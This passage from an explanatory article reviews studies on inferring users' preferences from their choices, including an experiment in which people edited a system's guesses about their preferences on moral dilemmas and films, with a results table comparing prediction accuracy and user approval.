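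Choices are also hard to interpret, because the options usually differ in many ways. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. The student probably wanted smaller classes, but Brown also comes first alphabetically, and a standard statistical model has no built-in reason to favour either explanation. Different kinds of behaviour can also suggest different preferences. In PRISM-X, the model that a participant rated or ranked highest was also the one they wrote to first or most often in only 30 to 39 percent of cases, compared with about 25 percent expected by chance with four models.

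Chen and colleagues tried to predict which of two responses a person would rate higher. A model with no personal information was right 65.8 percent of the time. Adding the person's slider settings or patterns learned from their other ratings produced no detectable improvement. Written feedback from other conversations helped most reliably, but added just 0.13 percentage points. Participants had a median of only six conversations. A longer history might reveal more, but without one, an assistant has little basis for overriding what a user has said.

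The harm a mistake could do matters too. If a user with a nut allergy orders a pecan pie, the assistant shouldn't conclude that the allergy has gone, because the pie may be for someone else. When a user's choices seem to contradict a statement, the assistant can state its guess and let the user correct it.

### Letting people edit the guesses

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this approach with 450 people who made choices in moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between films. For each kind of choice, a language model wrote reasons for choosing various options and condensed them into ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth and action intensity for films.

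Each participant made 20 choices. About a third of them just chose. For the rest, the system displayed three guesses about their preferences after every choice. Some could keep or remove each guess, while others could change its level, for example from "like" to "indifferent". The system then estimated θ, the weight that the person gives each dimension, by minimizing

error in predicting the choices + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖².

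The values in θ̄ come from the guesses as the participant left them. The λ term keeps the weights small, and the μ term pulls them toward the participant's edits. If μ is zero, the edits have no effect.

At the end, participants compared two summaries of their preferences, one that used their edits and one based on their choices alone. The table shows how much the edits improved predictions of choices held back from the model, and which summary people preferred. A positive preference score means people preferred the summary with edits.

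| Choices and type of edit | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, keep or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, change the level | +2.3 | +0.64 |
| Films, keep or remove | −0.7 | +1.07 |
| Films, change the level | +2.6 | +1.37 |

People preferred the edited summary in all four groups, but the edits made predictions more accurate in only three. The fourth group, which could only keep or remove guesses about films, still clearly preferred the edited summary. A user's approval of a summary is therefore weak evidence that it will predict what they choose. The summary could still describe what they want better than their choices do, but a test of predicted choices can't show that. The comparison between approval and accuracy is also imperfect, because participants judged summaries made with the model's original settings, while the accuracy figures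 come from settings the researchers tuned afterward.

Edits helped most when the system had seen only a few choices, and their advantage shrank as it saw more. They could therefore be most useful to someone new to an assistant. For example, if a user twice picked the shorter of two answers, the assistant could display "likes concise answers", and the user could correct it if they had preferred short answers only because the questions were simple.

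Wojtowicz and colleagues haven't tested such edits with people choosing between chatbot responses. They derived 15 dimensions for responses, including conciseness, structure and depth, but these captured only 6 percent of the variation between responses, compared with about 15 percent for films and dilemmas. An editable summary built on these dimensions could leave out much of what distinguishes responses from each other.
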